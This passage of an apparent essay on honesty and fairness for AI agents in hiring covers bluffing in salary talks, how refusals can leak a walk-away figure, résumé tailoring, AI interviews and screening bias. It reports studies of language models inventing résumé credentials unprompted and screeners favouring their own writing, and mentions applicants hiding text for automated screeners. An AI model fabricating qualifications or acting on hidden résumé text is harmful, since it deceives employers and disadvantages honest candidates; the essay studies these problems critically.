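| Lie of omission | "That would depend on all sorts of things." (The agent implies that no figure exists.) |
| Outright lie | "$125,000." |
| Disclosure | "$112,000." |

The first two replies are honest and usually enough. OpenAI prefers an outright lie to disclosure because an attacker could ask question after question, and a refusal would confirm a correct guess. A hiring agent can avoid that problem by refusing in a way that confirms nothing, so it never has to choose between the last two rows.

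OpenAI also permits such lies only to protect instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. A candidate who mentions the $112,000 offer in passing hasn't explicitly marked it as confidential. The agent must still keep the number private, because confidentiality is one of an agent's basic duties, but that duty doesn't permit lying about it.

The three standards treat the six kinds of statement roughly as follows.

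| Statement | Law of misrepresentation | Lawyers' rules | OpenAI's 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, probably even if the user asks |
| Invented rival offer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, probably even if the user asks |
| False walk-away point | Usually lawful | Usually allowed | Forbidden unless someone explicitly asks |
| Feigned enthusiasm | Usually lawful | Usually allowed | Forbidden unless someone explicitly asks |
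| True but misleading statement | Often forbidden | Depends on what it implies | Forbidden by default |
| Refusal to answer | Lawful, unless an earlier statement needs correcting | Allowed, unless it would assist a fraud | Allowed |

### Whether an agent may bluff about its limit

The standards disagree most clearly about false claims about a walk-away point, which can also move the salary by thousands of dollars. Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of this kind of bluff in his 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* He compared business to poker, where nobody calls a player a liar for betting heavily on a weak hand, because everyone expects it. He thought that business also had its own accepted rules, and that a bluff within the law was no moral failing. The legal scholar James White wrote in 1980 that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point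 "is the essence of negotiation", a line that Rubin quotes.

Rubin also quotes an opposing view from 1975 by Judge Alvin Rubin. Judge Rubin wanted lawyers to act honestly and in good faith, so that people dealing with them would not need the caution of someone buying supposedly antique jugs in a bazaar. He rejected the idea that honesty is only a rule of the game, to be kept because the other players keep it. He also thought that a lawyer should not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other side. An employer's agent following that principle would not take advantage of a candidate's misreading of the posted range to hire them at $60,000.

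Carr's comparison to poker fits hiring badly. Poker players choose to play and know the rules. Candidates need a job, and most employed adults in the Pew survey mentioned earlier had not asked for more money the last time they were hired, so it is hard to argue that candidates have agreed to bluffing.

The convention is even weaker for software. The ABA's test depends on what a listener would reasonably believe. When a human manager says that $118,000 is the limit, an experienced candidate takes it as a bargaining position, since managers often find more money. But in a system like Orbis's, the ceiling is a number in the settings, and a candidate could reasonably think the system was reporting that number. In that case, saying that $118,000 is the limit when the ceiling is higher would be a false statement of fact under the ABA's test.

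Scale matters too, because a provider that permits bluffing sets a policy for thousands of negotiations, whereas a manager might bluff a few dozen times a year. Suppose employers notice that a certain agent's "final" figures usually come down by $6,000. They will start subtracting $6,000, and once they all do, bluffing gains the agent nothing. If only some do, the agent gains at the expense of employers who don't know to do this, such as small firms hiring for the first time. When the employer's agent bluffs, the losers are mostly candidates, who negotiate too rarely to learn the pattern.

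Bluffs can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose the employer's ceiling were $120,000 instead of $135,000. A salary of $116,000 would leave each side $4,000 better off than no deal. If the candidate's agent claims a minimum of $125,000 and the employer believes it, the talks end and both sides lose that gain. The agent can save the deal only by admitting that $125,000 wasn't the real minimum. If it had only *asked* for $125,000, it could have accepted less without contradicting itself.

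The best argument for allowing bluffs is that it's unfair for a candidate, who may lawfully bluff in person, to lose that option by using an agent, especially against a manager who bluffs freely. An honest agent will probably get less than a skilled liar in some negotiations. But it can open high, hold out for a better offer, cite market pay and refuse to discuss the candidate's minimum, and these tactics probably achieve much of what lying about that minimum would.

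On balance, an agent representing either side should not state a false walk-away point, even if its principal asks. Such a bluff is usually lawful, so refusing is an exception to the duty of obedience, and the provider should explain this exception before the talks begin. A principal who still wants to make the claim can make it personally.

### How refusals can reveal the number

Refusing to discuss a limit protects it only if the agent refuses consistently. An agent designed to be honest might deny wrong guesses and decline to comment on correct ones. An employer could then work out the limit in a few minutes, even though the agent never lied or stated it.

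Suppose the employer assumes that the candidate's minimum is a whole number of thousands in the posted range, from $105,000 to $140,000. That leaves 36 possibilities. The employer starts in the middle and asks whether the minimum is above $122,000. It isn't, so the agent says no, which rules out half the possibilities.

| "Is the minimum above ...?" | Agent's reply | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
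| $122,000 | "No." | $105,000 to $122,000 |
| $113,000 | "No." | $105,000 to $113,000 |
| $109,000 | "I can't comment." | $110,000 to $113,000 |
| $111,000 | "I can't comment." | $112,000 or $113,000 |
| $112,000 | "No." | $112,000 |

Five questions are enough to find this candidate's minimum. No minimum in the range would take more than six, because each question roughly halves the list and six halvings are enough for up to 64 possibilities. OpenAI describes the same weakness in models that protect a secret text. An attacker can guess each possible next word and treat a refusal as confirmation.

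The agent should therefore give the same reply, in the same words, whether the guess is right, wrong or absurd. It shouldn't deny even a guess that the minimum is $200,000. It should also take the same time to reply, because pausing to consult its client only when the figure is close would reveal that the guess is nearly right. If the employer asks about $118,000, the agent can invite it to offer that amount.

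An employer's agent is more at risk of revealing its limit than a candidate's agent, because many candidates negotiate against the same salary ceiling. Six applicants for one job could each ask a single question and compare the answers on a forum, and none of the conversations would look suspicious in the employer's log. Agents on both sides will inevitably reveal some information, since turning down $110,000 reveals something about an agent's limit however carefully it words the reply.

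### When silence looks like bad news

Always refusing to reveal a walk-away point works well because a party usually can't prove what its walk-away point is. Staying silent is harder when a fact is easy to prove. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why a buyer should take a seller's silence about quality as bad news.

The same reasoning applies to an employer that advertises a target bonus of 10% of salary. Suppose it can prove what share of the target it paid last year, and that candidates think every share from zero to 100% is equally likely. If all employers kept quiet, candidates would expect 50%, so any employer that had paid more than 50% would gain by publishing its figure. Candidates would then know that the silent employers had paid less than 50%, and would expect about 25% from them, so every employer above 25% would want to publish too.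 This continues until only the employers that paid no bonus have nothing to gain from publishing.

The full result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and can't be faked, and if candidates know that the employer has the figure and notice when it withholds it. In practice, a company may refuse just because it has a policy of not discussing bonuses. A refusal is still some evidence of a low payout, so a candidate's agent should ask for last year's figure and warn its client if the employer won't give it.

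The same inference can hurt candidates. Someone with another offer can usually show the letter, so an employer may conclude from silence that there is no offer or that it is a poor one. An agent whose client has an offer at $130,000 should usually suggest showing the letter, if the client agrees and it isn't confidential. If the client's offer is at $112,000, the agent should keep it private and put up with the inference.

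A provider could weaken that inference by having its agent refuse to discuss rival offers for every client. Silence would then reveal nothing about any one of them. But clients with excellent offers would lose an advantage to protect the others. The agent owes loyalty to each client separately, so each client should decide whether the agent may discuss their rival offers.

The same problem arises for an agent known for never lying about limits. If it sometimes stated a minimum, it would do so when the minimum was high, and employers would take its silence to mean a low one. The agent is better off never stating minimums.

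### Health, family and past pay

A provider should have its agent decline to answer questions about health, pregnancy and family plans by default, using the same words for every client. Employment law often restricts these questions, and people who can't give the reassuring answer may lose a job they could do well. If agents for healthy candidates volunteered that their clients had no medical conditions, employers would soon draw conclusions about candidates whose agents said nothing. A client can still choose to disclose a condition, for example to ask for an adjustment at work.

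An agent may be more likely to reveal this kind of information by trying to be helpful than by giving in to pressure. Suppose a client needs to work from home on Tuesdays because of medical treatment. The agent should ask for Tuesdays at home without giving the reason, even if the reason would make the request more persuasive, unless the client has agreed to share it. If a client spent 2024 caring for a parent, the agent can say that they were out of paid work that year and are now available full time. This is true and doesn't imply that they had a job.

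Past pay is sensitive because it can pull the offer down. An employer willing to pay $135,000 may offer much less once it learns that the candidate earns $88,000 now. Many US states and cities restrict employers from asking about past pay. If the employer asks, the agent can decline to answer and say what pay the candidate wants. It should not inflate the old salary, because that is a fact the employer can check and is often material to the negotiation.

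### Saying that it is an AI

Knowing that a refusal or a claim about a limit came from software affects how people interpret it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers don't have to give it when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

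The duty clearly covers an AI interviewer that phones candidates in Paris. It probably also covers a candidate's agent that emails a recruiter on its own. It less clearly covers an email that the agent drafts and the candidate reads and sends, since the candidate is then dealing with the recruiter. When two agents exchange messages only with each other, neither is interacting directly with a person, though people may read the messages later.

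Agents should identify themselves as AI even where no law requires it. If a recruiter sincerely asks whether the candidate is on the line, a false "yes" could easily be a material misstatement, particularly in an interview meant to assess the candidate. Keeping the underlying model secret is less serious. In OpenAI's GPT-4 example, the chatbot hides which model it runs on but still calls itself a bot.

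An agent should also make clear which side it represents. The ABA's comment on Rule 4.1, as Rubin reproduces it, lets a lawyer keep a principal's existence private unless doing so would be fraud, and recruiters sometimes advertise jobs without naming the company. But a candidate who doesn't know the company's name should still know that the agent works for the employer. A candidate who thinks a friendly interviewer is neutral may mention the $112,000 offer, so before an AI interviewer asks about pay, it should tell the candidate that it is an AI and negotiates for the employer.

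## Applying for jobs and screening applicants

Before anyone discusses pay, a job seeker's agent may have described its client to a hundred employers, and an employer's agent may have rejected most of the people who applied. Candidates rarely learn why an employer turned them down, and employers can't check most of what they read in applications. Each side therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the other side's agent.

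### Tailoring a résumé without inventing experience

Every résumé is selective. A careers adviser would tell a candidate to leave out the summer job, put the most relevant project first and use the employer's term for a skill the candidate really has. An agent may make the same choices for a candidate, but it may not change the facts.

| What is true | Tailoring | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote simple sales reports in SQL | "Wrote sales reports in SQL" | "Advanced SQL" |
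| Helped to run a project with six people | "Helped run a six-person project" | "Led a team of six" |
| Designed posters and brochures | Lists the posters first for an advertising job | "Designed user interfaces" |
| Finished half of an accounting course | Leaves it out, or says "half completed" | "Certified accountant" |

A useful test is whether the candidate could comfortably defend each line with a former manager in the room.

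Language models often add unsupported claims to résumés without being asked to. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten synthetic résumés for two job adverts each, using a prompt that neither invited nor forbade invention. Of 60 rewritten résumés, 58 contained at least one claim that the original didn't support, and the average was 6.8. The originals had no names, and in six cases the model made up identity details. Many of the other additions were small embellishments, so a résumé with an unsupported claim wasn't necessarily fraudulent.

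Takano tried two remedies. Strict factual rules in the prompt cut the average to 0.92 unsupported claims per résumé, but half the résumés still had at least one. In a separate test without those rules, Takano followed a written protocol to compare each résumé with a list of the candidate's real experience. Takano caught every invented identity but missed nearly half of the plausible new claims, and 75% of the résumés still contained something unsupported. A tired candidate approving many résumés would probably miss more. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, invented no identities but still added unsupported claims to 18 of 20 résumés.

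The résumés written without safeguards also scored slightly higher on job match, partly because the model had invented the matching qualifications. A provider that uses match scores to improve its agent could therefore unintentionally reward fabrication.

An agent should work from a list of facts the client has confirmed, and show the client its changes instead of a finished page. If an advert asks for experience that isn't on the list, the agent should ask the client about it. People who have worked in several fields need the most care, because Takano found that models tend to turn experience in one field into credentials in another.

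Some applicants also hide text in a résumé that an automated screener will read and a person won't see. A quarter of employers in the UK and Ireland had come across this, according to a survey described in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026). Hiding text deceives the employer even if every hidden word is true, because its purpose is to influence the decision without the employer noticing. An agent should refuse to do it, even if its client tells it to.

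### The cost of mass applications

An agent can apply for a hundred jobs as easily as for ten. This helps a job seeker who is the only one doing it, but nobody gains if everyone does it, because the number of jobs stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, and employers choose at random.

| Applications per person | Applications per job | Chance that each succeeds | Expected offers per person |
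|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Someone who sends ten applications while everyone else sends a hundred can expect only about 0.05 offers. Each applicant therefore has a reason to send a hundred too, even though applicants as a group would be better off if they all went back to ten.

Something similar seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short remote jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compared about 33,000 coding jobs posted before the release of ChatGPT with about 28,000 posted after it. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. The number of applications employers considered rose less, from about 12 to 17 per job, as estimated from clicks and rankings. Other changes in the market may have contributed to the increase in applications.

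Mass applying also has drawbacks for the principal. Fortune (2025) reported that some applicants who used AI to send thousands of applications a day arrived at interviews unsure what the company did. Each application also gives personal data to another company, which may not be hiring. Axios (2026) cites data from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, suggesting that 18–22% of posted jobs in a typical quarter are "ghost jobs", which employers aren't actively trying to fill.

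Carefully editing an AI-written application may improve a worker's chance of getting an offer. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI writing tool on the same site and found that workers sent most of its drafts with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, and an increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise equal to about 66% of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. But workers may have edited more for jobs that suited them, so the editing didn't necessarily cause the offers.

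An agent has no duty to hold back a good application for the benefit of other applicants. But a provider with 10,000 clients has a conflict of interest if it sends all of them to the same vacancies, because each new application lowers the chances of its other clients. A sensible default is to apply only where the client meets the main requirements and would attend an interview. Once the client accepts a job, the agent should withdraw the remaining applications, which does the client no harm and helps everyone still looking.

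### Taking a test or interview for the candidate

Employers set tests to find out what the candidate can do. If an agent secretly takes the test, the result misrepresents the candidate's ability much as a false credential would, and the candidate may end up in a job they can't do. Some employers allow AI in tests because the job involves using it. If the instructions don't mention AI, the agent should help the candidate prepare and suggest asking the employer what AI use is allowed.

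An agent can answer factual questions on an application, such as the client's notice period or right to work, if the client has confirmed the answers. It needs more caution with questions that test the applicant, such as "Describe a time you resolved a conflict." The agent may help the client tell a true story clearly, but the story must come from the client.

The same distinction applies to interviews. An agent may help a candidate practice beforehand, but it shouldn't give them answers to read aloud as their own, or imitate their face and voice. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune, 65% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively, including by reading from AI-written scripts, hiding prompts in résumés and appearing as deepfakes.

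An AI interviewer still hears from the candidate, but if the candidate sends an AI, the interviewer has only software to assess. This difference weakens the argument a candidate might make that applicants should be able to send an AI to an interview if employers can. The argument is stronger when a first call covers only dates and salary expectations. An agent that openly identifies itself could handle that call, although the employer may refuse to speak to it.

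### What a good cover letter used to show

Honest use of AI can also make applications less useful to employers. A tailored cover letter once showed that the applicant had read the advert and cared enough to spend time on the application. Economists call this a *signal*, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence. An action that takes effort can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do, since they will then do more of it. If the action becomes easy for everyone, it reveals very little.

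Galdin and Silbert tested this on Freelancer.com. They had a language model score applications on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Questions about customisation counted double, and a worker who pasted in an old application got no credit on them.

Before ChatGPT, submitting an application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because workers who spent more time on an application scored higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully. The average application took only about a minute and a half, so even a small effort was informative.

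By 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about $15. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time to write scored higher, and scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. These are simulated results for an extreme case in a market for small freelance tasks.

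Cui and colleagues found that after Freelancer.com introduced the tool in April 2023, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months, so the damage may be smaller than in the simulation, or slower to appear. Relying on reputation also puts people looking for their first job at a disadvantage to established workers.

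An agent helps an applicant more by finding evidence that an employer can check than by polishing the cover letter again. It might suggest a work sample, a referee who will answer the phone, or a short account of a project with details that only someone who worked on it would know. Such evidence matters most for newcomers, who have no track record.

### What the employer's agent should judge

An employer's agent owes its loyalty to the employer and doesn't owe any applicant a job. Its basic task is to find people who can do the work, so it should base its criteria on the work and agree on them with the hiring manager before it reads any applications. If the job involves reconciling accounts, experience of doing so is relevant. An elegant opening paragraph is probably relevant only if the job involves writing.

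Discrimination law also limits these criteria. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination based on race, sex and age (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

The agent should also describe the job accurately. If the employer is only collecting names for the future, the agent should say so in the advert, and it should take the advert down if the company cancels the vacancy. An AI interviewer that doesn't know how often the team works weekends should say so, since a reassuring guess could lead someone to leave a better job. Candidates increasingly check what employers tell them. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) describes job seekers using AI to look for inconsistencies.

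Applicants for the same job should face the same criteria and questions. Software makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it, because a model may score the same application differently the next time. An applicant who falls just below the cut-off on one run might pass on another, so a person should review borderline cases.

### Screeners that prefer their own writing

A screening model can favour applicants because it wrote part of their résumés, a reason no employer would choose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several language models rewrote only the summary at the top, using the rest of the résumé as the source. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person and chose the stronger.

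Most models strongly preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for writing quality, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the main models. The bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other. At 82%, a model choosing between two equally good summaries picks its own about 91 times in 100.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's screening model to write their résumés were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17–63%.

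The test was artificial in one important way, since the models saw only the summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 combinations of candidate and job, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letters, the largest average gain for any writing model was 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12.

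The remaining bias could keep people from getting interviews. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Small models that run free on a laptop did worst, which puts applicants who can't pay for a subscription at a disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues compared AI-written letters only with each other, so their smaller figures don't show that the penalty for writing without AI has gone away.

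Employers need to test the whole set-up they plan to use, because choosing a model with a good reputation isn't enough to prevent this bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine screeners when it read only letters and the least biased when it also had the CV. Employers can also have the screener extract facts from each application first and score only those facts, which should remove much of the influence of style.

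A candidate's agent could exploit the bias by finding out which model an employer uses and rewriting the résumé with it. This isn't deception if every statement stays true. But it gives the employer no new information about the candidate, and once everyone does it, no candidate gains an advantage. The employer is in a much better position to fix the problem than the applicants.

### Interviews by AI

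The best evidence on AI interviewers comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a field experiment in the Philippines with a recruitment firm. The firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs and received about 70,000 applications. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

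Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. The AI's interviews covered slightly more of the required topics, and reports of gender discrimination were lower, at 3.30% with the AI compared with 5.98% with human interviewers.

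A higher offer rate benefits the firm only if the extra hires can do the work. In the revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gain mainly to consistency. When many human recruiters conduct the same interview, each does it a little differently, which makes applicants harder to compare.

These results support having AI ask the questions and people make the decisions. They don't show that an AI should reject applicants on its own. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that they come from one firm and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment subsidiary of the firm's parent group, though the experiment had been registered in advance.

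In the experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. An employer that treated all of these as failed interviews would reject many people without learning anything about them. The agent should offer a human interview or another attempt, and make the offer easy to find.

Given a choice, 78% of applicants in the experiment picked the AI. But in a US survey reported by Axios, 38% of job seekers had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. The results may differ partly because the Philippine applicants knew a person would review the conversation. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports Greenhouse data from 2,832 job seekers who would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules.

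### Real candidates rejected as fake

Employers also have to deal with applicants who don't exist or aren't who they say they are, and some now reject real people by mistake. In November 2026, Greenhouse published a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports that around 90% said they had turned away real candidates they thought were AI. The figure was 89% among the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland.

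The figure is the share of recruiters who believe this has happened to them, perhaps only once. It doesn't mean employers reject 90% of real candidates. A recruiter who rejected someone without speaking to them may also never learn whether the person was real. Greenhouse sells AI interviews, and its chief executive recommended them as the solution when the company announced the results.

A screening agent can easily mistake real applicants for fake ones, because most applicants are real. Take an invented example in which 50 of 1,000 applications are fake, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. It flags 40 fakes and 95 real people, so about 70% of the applicants it flags are real.

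Detectors can also confuse fake applicants, whom the employer should reject, with real applicants who used AI to write a letter, as most job seekers now do. Penalising the real applicants also encourages odd behaviour. The headline of Cawley's *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (2026) describes young job seekers rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

If an employer's agent suspects that an applicant is fake, it should check before rejecting them. It could ask for a short video call with a person, or for proof of identity at a later stage, when fewer applicants have to hand over documents. It should base the request on specific evidence, such as a contradictory employment history, not on polished prose. A candidate's agent can help by keeping dates consistent across applications and giving the employer a way to reach the candidate directly.

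### What a rejected applicant is owed

Greenhouse reports in *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* that 51% of people who completed an AI interview never heard back, while 28% advanced and 13% received a formal rejection. Recruiters often blame the number of applications, which is a reasonable excuse for a person with 2,000 emails to answer but a weak one for software that has just held a 15-minute conversation with each applicant.

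The employer's agent should tell every applicant when they are out of consideration. It doesn't have to write a detailed critique or reveal how the other candidates did, but any reason it gives must be true. Telling someone that the company chose "a candidate with more experience" when the system rejected them for a missing keyword is a lie, and it may lead them to fix the wrong problem. Applicants should also have a way to correct factual errors, such as when software misreads a date and records that they had no recent work.

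An agent that is loyal to the employer should avoid arbitrary screening, partly because it loses good candidates. Only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people, according to Axios. An agent that discards applicants because of their writing software is doing its job badly, even if its employer never notices.

An employer's interest in hiring well doesn't fully protect applicants. When hundreds of qualified people apply for one post, a company can reject most of them for silly reasons and still hire someone good. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, when employers lost the ability to identify the best workers, workers were worse off, while employers were slightly better off overall because they paid lower wages.

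An employer that advertises a job invites people to spend time showing that they can do it, so applicants also have a claim: they can reasonably expect to be judged on that ability. This claim is stronger when hundreds of employers use the same screening model, because the same people may be rejected by all of them. A manager with a strange dislike of one font affects only a few applicants, who can apply elsewhere.

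An employer with too many qualified applicants could fairly choose among them by lottery. The last step wouldn't be based on merit, but a lottery gives each of them the same chance and doesn't keep excluding the same people. It would also be easy to explain to those who weren't chosen.

An employer may insist on a lawful but pointless requirement, such as a degree for a job that people without one do well. The agent should warn the hiring manager that the rule will exclude good candidates and suggest testing applicants' skills directly. If the manager still wants the rule, the agent can follow it, but it should state the requirement in the advert so that people without a degree don't waste time applying.

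## Bargaining over pay and terms

Once an employer has chosen a candidate, the two sides still have to agree on pay and other terms. An agent for either side estimates both sides' walk-away points, makes an opening offer, concedes, trades one term for another, and accepts or leaves. In the running example, the candidate still has another offer at $112,000, and the employer has authorised up to $135,000.

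### Estimating both walk-away points

When an agent asks its principal for a limit, it should ask about more than salary. Suppose the candidate values working from home at $6,000 a year, and the rival job is in an office. The candidate would then accept as little as $112,000 for an office job but $106,000 for a remote one. If remote work would cost the employer $2,000 a year, perhaps for equipment and travel to team meetings, the employer would pay up to $135,000 for an office job and $133,000 for a remote one. The candidate's agent would wrongly turn down a remote job at $108,000 if it had recorded only "$112,000".

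The agent has to estimate the other side's limit, and it should use a range. For example, a candidate's agent might look at pay for similar jobs, the posted pay range and how long the job has been open, and estimate that the employer's limit is between $120,000 and $142,000. If the employer then offers $122,000, the agent can rule out any limit below that.

The employer also estimates the candidate's best outside offer, partly from what the candidate asks for. In *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*, Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026) randomly varied the counteroffers that recruiters saw. When a candidate asked for more than the employer's salary range, recruiters' estimates of that candidate's best outside offer rose by about $13,000. A high request can therefore have some of the same effect as a bluff about other offers.

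### Opening and conceding

A candidate's agent should open by asking for a figure near the top of what it can support with evidence, and give that evidence. If it opens at $124,000, it gives up any chance of $130,000, but if it opens at $200,000, the employer may conclude that no deal is possible.

Who speaks first seems to matter little. In the PieArena benchmark, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the model that sent the first message had a small disadvantage. If two equally skilled models bargained over price alone, the first speaker would get about 46% of the gain and its opponent 54%. The disadvantage was smaller when the models negotiated several terms.

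Suppose the employer opens at $116,000 and the candidate's agent asks for $131,000.

| Round | Employer offers | Candidate's agent asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $116,000 | $131,000 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $127,000 |
| 3 | $122,000 | $125,000 |

Each side moves by $4,000 and then by $2,000. The agent waits for a reply before conceding again, because the employer would learn from two concessions in a row that it can get more by waiting. If nothing else changes, the two sides will probably settle near $123,500.

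A side that seems impatient usually gets less. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of a product and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompts told both agents how much of a deal's value each side would keep with every extra round, which in some negotiations was 90% for one side and 40% for the other. Among the factors that Liang and Xu varied, these settings explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gain.

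A round between two models takes seconds, so this impatience came only from the prompt. A hiring agent should therefore keep its client's urgency private, and a provider shouldn't tell it to hurry when the client can wait. The effect may be weaker in hiring, where neither side knows exactly how patient the other is.

Liang and Xu also compared the models with a theoretical optimum, the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive.

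| | Models | Theoretical optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gain, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Liang and Xu acknowledge that the last row is a stress test, because the prompts set such a high penalty for delay. An extra round does almost no harm when both agents have full authority. It does more harm if a manager takes two days to approve each offer while the candidate's other offer is about to expire.

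### Trading salary for remote work

When the two sides are at $122,000 and $125,000, the candidate's agent would do better to ask about remote work than to keep pushing on salary. Remote work is worth $6,000 to the candidate and costs the employer $2,000, so including it raises the total gain from $23,000 to $27,000.

| Deal | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
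| $123,500, office | $11,500 | $11,500 | $23,000 |
| $123,500, remote | $17,500 | $9,500 | $27,000 |
| $121,400, remote | $15,400 | $11,600 | $27,000 |
| $119,500, remote | $13,500 | $13,500 | $27,000 |
| $117,600, remote | $11,600 | $15,400 | $27,000 |

An even split puts the salary at $119,500. Compared with the office job at $123,500, the candidate gives up $4,000 in pay for something worth $6,000, and the employer saves $4,000 by providing something that costs $2,000, so each is $2,000 better off. Any pay cut between $2,000 and $6,000 would benefit both sides, but they can find this trade only if at least one reveals something about its priorities.

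The side that reveals too much can lose most of the benefit. If the candidate's agent says that remote work is worth exactly $6,000, the employer can offer $117,600. The candidate is only $100 better off than in the office at $123,500, while the employer gains $3,900. If the employer reveals its $2,000 cost instead, the candidate's agent can hold out for $121,400, and the employer gains only $100. Openness helps to create the gain but also makes it easier for the other side to take it, a tension that David Lax and James Sebenius called the *negotiator's dilemma* in 1986.

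Lying about priorities can eliminate the gain from a trade. Suppose the candidate's agent pretends that remote work is worth only $1,500, hoping to get it cheaply, while the employer's agent pretends that it costs $5,000. Both agents would conclude that the trade isn't worthwhile, and the candidate and employer would miss out on a combined gain of $4,000 a year.

The agent can reveal less by saying what its client wants without stating what it is worth to them. It can say that its client would value remote work and ask whether the employer could offer it. It can also propose two packages, such as $127,000 in the office or $123,000 remote. The remote package leaves the employer and the candidate each $2,000 better off. The employer learns that the candidate would give up $4,000 for remote work, but not that they would give up as much as $6,000.

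Sometimes the two sides want the same thing without knowing it. If both prefer a March start but each assumes the other wants February, agents that don't reveal their preferences may settle on a date neither side likes. An agent usually has little to lose by asking early about terms like the start date.

Both sides can also gain when their predictions differ. In one PieArena case, an inventor and a company disagree about whether a product will win regulatory approval, so they can benefit from a payment that depends on approval. In hiring, a salesperson might think they have an 80% chance of reaching a target, while the employer thinks the chance is 40%. By their own estimates, a $5,000 bonus for reaching it is worth an average of $4,000 to the salesperson and costs the employer an average of $2,000. The contract needs to define the target clearly, particularly if the employer can later change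 the sales territory.

### Accepting or leaving

Before accepting, the agent has to value the whole package and compare it with the principal's outside option. In PieArena, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the value of its own deal every time, but Grok 3 did so in 15% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 5%. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions in the prompt to reject such offers. The middle group did this in 0.6%, and the strongest never did.

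A provider should therefore calculate a package's value with ordinary code before checking it against the limit. The agent should also send the complete terms to the other side for confirmation. The PieArena interface recorded a deal with a human player only when both sides confirmed identical terms, a sensible rule for real offers too.

Models don't always walk away when they should. When Zhu and colleagues were choosing models for PieArena, they gave 232 of them a property negotiation in which no acceptable deal existed. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts.

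### PieArena's job-offer tests

In two PieArena cases, *SnyderMed* and *Hire Talent*, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and benefits such as vacation. Each side has a private outside option and private values for the terms. They exchange messages for up to six rounds.

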